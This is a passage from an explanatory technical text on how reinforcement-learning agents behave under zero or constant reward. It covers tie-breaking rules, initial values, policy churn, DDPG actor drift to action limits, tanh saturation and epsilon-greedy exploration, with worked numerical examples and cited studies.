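Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)],

where η is the learning rate and the maximum is over the actions b available in the next state s′. If all values start at zero and every reward is zero, the term in brackets is always zero, so the values never change. The tie rule then makes every decision.

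A first-index agent always takes action 0. If the designer listed the left-hand door first, the robot goes back and forth between the hall and the closet and never reaches the workshop. Under a last-index rule, it goes back and forth between the hall and the workshop and always pulls lever 4. In a grid where action 0 means "up", a first-index agent walks to the top wall and keeps pushing against it.

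If the software breaks ties at random on every step, the robot chooses each door half the time and each lever a quarter of the time, which is the uniform policy. If it shuffles the list of actions only once, before the run starts, the robot again repeats the same choices throughout the run, and the random shuffle determines which ones.

### How initial values decide between repeating and cycling

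With a nonzero reward, the initial values matter too. Suppose the robot stands in front of three buttons, and pressing any of them gives a reward of 1 and leaves the robot where it is. With γ = 0.9, each button has a true value of 10. The learning rate is 0.5, and the robot breaks ties by pressing the first button.

If all three values start at 20, the first press has a target of 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. The value of button 1 moves halfway there, to 19.5. The other two are still at 20, so the robot presses button 2 next and then button 3. All three are then at 19.5, and the cycle starts again. Each round shrinks the distance to 10 by 5%, so after 90 rounds the values are within 0.1 of 10. The robot presses the buttons equally often, as it would under a uniform policy, but in a predictable order.

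The cycle ends after several hundred rounds, when the changes become too small for 64-bit arithmetic to record. From then on, the values stay tied and the robot always presses button 1.

If the values start at 0, the first target is 1, and the value of button 1 rises to 0.5. That value is now the highest, so the robot presses button 1 again and the value rises to 0.975. With further presses it approaches 10, while the other two values stay at 0. The values differ only because the robot never tried the other buttons, but someone who read them would see a strong preference for button 1.

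If the values start at 10, the target is 1 + 9 = 10, so the values never change. The tie-breaking rule then determines every action, as it does when the reward and initial values are zero.

In general, an agent whose initial values are all equal cycles through the actions if those values are above the true value and repeats its first action if they are below it. Many programs start all values at zero. The agent then repeats its first action if the constant reward is 1, follows the tie-breaking rule if it is 0, and cycles if it is −1, which makes the true value −10. In policy gradient methods, baselines below and above the reward have similar effects.

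Small random initial values remove the ties but not the pattern. If the three buttons start at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.02 and the reward is 1, the robot presses button 2 forever. If the reward is 0, the value of button 2 shrinks by 5% per press. After eight presses it falls below 0.02, and the robot switches to button 3.

### Neural networks and policy churn

Large tasks have too many states for a table, so a neural network estimates the action values instead. Its random initial weights give nearly every action a slightly different score, so exact ties are rare. The tie-breaking rule therefore hardly matters, and the initial weights determine what the agent does first.

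These first choices may not last, because every update changes weights that the network uses for all states. In 2022, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often the top-scoring action changes in DoubleDQN, an algorithm that learns to play Atari video games. A single update changed it in about 10% of all states, or about a million times per state over a training run of ten million updates. They had asked more than 50 practitioners, including three inventors of the original algorithm, how many updates such a change would take, and the median answer was 1,000.

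Most of this churn did not improve the agent's play. In Pong, the top action still changed in about 5% of states per update after performance had stopped improving. Schaul and colleagues explain that many different policies can earn the same reward, for instance when an action has no effect or two routes lead to the same place. When the reward is constant and the task never ends, all policies earn the same reward.

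The changes were not mostly swaps between equivalent actions, and adding redundant actions had little effect on churn. Small gaps between scores did matter, since an algorithm designed to widen them reduced churn substantially. Churn persisted when the researchers trained on a fixed set of data and when they replaced the moving targets of Q-learning with observed returns. It dropped sharply only when they trained just the network's final, linear layer. They concluded that churn probably requires both a network in which each update can affect every state and a noisy learning process.

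None of these tests used a constant reward. In an endless task, a constant reward makes all actions equally valuable, so even a tiny update could change which action scores highest. But it also removes one source of noise, because the network can in principle fit a constant exactly. Once there is no error, updates stop, and the agent would keep whichever action was ahead. Whether training reaches zero error probably depends on the optimizer, because some optimizers rescale small gradients and so keep making sizeable changes.

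*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) extends the analysis to agents with separate value and policy networks. When the value network's output for some state changes unexpectedly, it misdirects the policy network's update. The changed policy then alters the value network's targets, so the two kinds of churn can amplify each other. The paper's remedy penalizes changes in the networks' outputs on a second batch of data that the main update doesn't use. This reduced churn and improved learning in several kinds of task.

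*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) traced a PPO agent's failure in a four-room grid to the same cause. Around the 50th round of training, the critic began to overestimate the value of squares along one wall. Ten rounds later, the policy was avoiding the bottom room, which was on the best route. A variant that evaluated each policy for longer before changing it overestimated less and found the best route.

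### Why small differences matter so much to argmax

Argmax depends only on the order of the scores, so a lead of 0.0001 has the same effect as a lead of 10. Suppose two training runs differ only in their random seeds. One network scores the left-hand door 0.0001 higher, and the other scores the right-hand door higher by the same amount. With argmax, the first robot always goes left and the second always goes right, whereas with softmax and α = 0.01, each robot would choose the two doors almost equally often.

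In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) studied how agents trained in the same way can behave differently even when they earn similar returns. They proved that two softmax policies stay close if α is large enough compared with the disagreement between their action values. In their idealized setting, where both runs share the same α and make exact updates, this disagreement shrinks at least as fast as γᵗ after t updates. At γ = 0.99, less than 0.01% remains after 1,000 updates. The softmax policies are then nearly identical at a fixed α, but even a tiny remaining difference can send two argmax agents through different doors.

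Their practical method, QED, compares two critics within one run, since it can't compare separate runs, and raises α in states where the critics disagree. Across 18 simulated control tasks, it reduced the differences between runs by up to a factor of 100 without lowering final performance, although the agents needed somewhat more experience. Under constant reward, α would shrink as the critics' disagreement shrank. The policy could then stay close to uniform if the disagreement reflects the size of the critics' errors. Hussing and colleagues add that a very small α could cause problems when rewards are rare.

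### Deterministic actors that drift to a limit

A program can't compare every possible action when actions are continuous, such as the force a motor applies. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) therefore trains a second network, the actor, to output a single action for each state. Each update moves this action in the direction that raises the value estimated by the first network, the critic.

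An actor can move far from its initial actions even when every action earns the same reward. Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019), in *The problem with DDPG*, tested this in DRIFT, an environment with no rewards and no terminal states. Each action was a step of up to 0.1 to the left or right, and the actor's initial actions were close to zero. In all ten runs, the actor quickly came to take the same full step in every state, either +0.1 or −0.1.

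The critic's initial estimates were close to zero but not perfectly flat. The actor moved toward actions with higher estimates, and there was no difference in reward to correct it. The critic's estimates soon settled, but by then the actor had reached the limit.

This drift can later prevent the agent from learning to earn a real reward. In a second environment, the agent started at position 0, and any step to the left, however small, earned a reward and ended the episode. The actor drifted to the right in about half of the runs. The critic could then learn that steps to the left earned a reward while its estimates stayed flat around the actor's choice of +0.1. Flat estimates give the actor no direction, so both networks stop changing. Matheron and colleagues proved that this deadlock is possible when the critic represents the values exactly.

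In practice, only about 1% of 10,000 runs got stuck, because real networks usually smooth the jump in value into a slope that the actor can follow. These runs failed even though the agent took a random action 10% of the time and regularly found the reward. All the runs that found the reward within the first 50 steps succeeded, compared with 87% of those that had not found it after 1,600 steps. Replacing the agent's experience with that of an optimal policy didn't help the failed runs. Soft actor-critic solved the task quickly, since it considers a range of actions around its current choice.

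Later work supports the idea that entropy keeps an actor away from its limits. *On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents* (2023) trained soft actor-critic with and without its entropy objective on a simulated humanoid that had to stand. The humanoid's actions stayed in the middle of the range with the objective but jumped between the two extremes without it, a pattern called bang-bang control. The objective discourages extreme actions because tanh, the usual squashing function, is nearly flat near the limits. The same spread before squashing produces much less spread in the final action there, so the agent loses entropy.

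The flat ends of tanh also make saturation hard to reverse. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) describes flight controllers whose inputs to tanh rose to between 5 and 10. The slope there is less than 0.001, so each update had less than a thousandth of its usual effect. Penalizing abrupt changes in the controls kept the slope above 0.6. Adding noise before tanh helps little once an actor has saturated. At an input of 4, noise of plus or minus 1 only moves the action between 0.995 and 0.9999. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) therefore limits the input before applying tanh.

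### Randomness that ignores the values

The simplest way to make an argmax agent less repetitive is ε-greedy exploration. With probability ε, the agent picks uniformly at random from all k actions, and otherwise it takes the top-scoring one. The top action therefore has a probability of 1 − ε + ε/k, and each of the others has ε/k. These probabilities depend only on which score is highest, whereas softmax probabilities depend on the gaps between scores. Xiao, Fan and colleagues consider it an advantage that designers can set ε directly and that ε-greedy exploration, unlike an entropy bonus, doesn't change what the agent is learning to maximize.

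ε-greedy does not by itself make the robot choose tied options equally often. With all values at zero, a first-index rule and ε = 0.1, the robot goes left 95% of the time and right 5% of the time. In the workshop, it pulls lever 1 with probability 92.5% and each of the others with probability 2.5%. If the values never change, this imbalance is permanent. A uniform policy requires either ε = 1 or random tie-breaking.

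The random actions can also change which action the agent repeats. Consider again the buttons that each give a reward of 1, with all values starting at zero. After the first press, button 1 has a value of 0.5. If the robot then randomly tries button 2, its target is 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45, so button 2's value rises to 0.725 and becomes the highest. If the robot tries button 2 one step later, its value reaches 0.94, but button 1 is already at 0.975 and remains the highest.

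Schaul and colleagues found that ε-greedy contributes less to exploration than its designers assumed. In many Atari games, DoubleDQN did about as well when they reduced ε from 0.01 to zero after the first 2% of training, because churn supplied enough variety. They removed most of the churn from the agent's behaviour by having it act with an older copy of the network, refreshed only every 120,000 frames. This sometimes lowered performance even with ε at 0.01. When they also reduced ε to zero, performance collapsed in most games.

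The two sources also produce different patterns. ε-greedy draws independently at every step, and the next top-scoring action often undoes a random one. A changed network can point the agent in a new direction for many steps. Schaul and colleagues therefore expect churn to produce more consistent exploration, although they did not measure this directly.

The difference can be large. Suppose the robot starts ten steps from the right-hand end of a corridor, and its top-scoring action is always to go left. With ε = 0.1, it goes right ten times in a row with probability 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. A uniform policy would do so once in 1,024 attempts on average. An argmax agent whose network happens to score "right" highest at all ten positions reaches the end every time.

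### Telling an arbitrary habit from random action

Once training stops, an argmax agent with a fixed tie rule takes the same action whenever it is in the same state, apart from rounding differences. If the environment is also deterministic and has finitely many states, the agent eventually revisits a state and then repeats the same loop. On a grid of 100 squares, the first revisit happens within 100 steps. A uniformly random agent on the same grid never settles into a loop.

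Over shorter periods, an argmax agent can seem purposeful. On a long line, an agent that always steps right is 100 positions from its start after 100 steps, while a random walker is typically about 10 away. But another argmax agent might step right at one position and left at the next, and spend all 100 steps moving between the two. Constant reward doesn't favour either pattern.

Training the robot many times can show that such a habit is arbitrary, which a single run may not. If the random initialization treats all actions alike, each of the two doors should be the favourite in about half of the runs, even if every individual robot always uses the same one. The drifting actors are consistent with this, since about half of them went right. With a first-index rule and equal initial values, retraining always gives the same result, so the designer has to change the order of the actions instead.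 If the robot's favourite door then changes, the habit came from the order in which the actions were listed.
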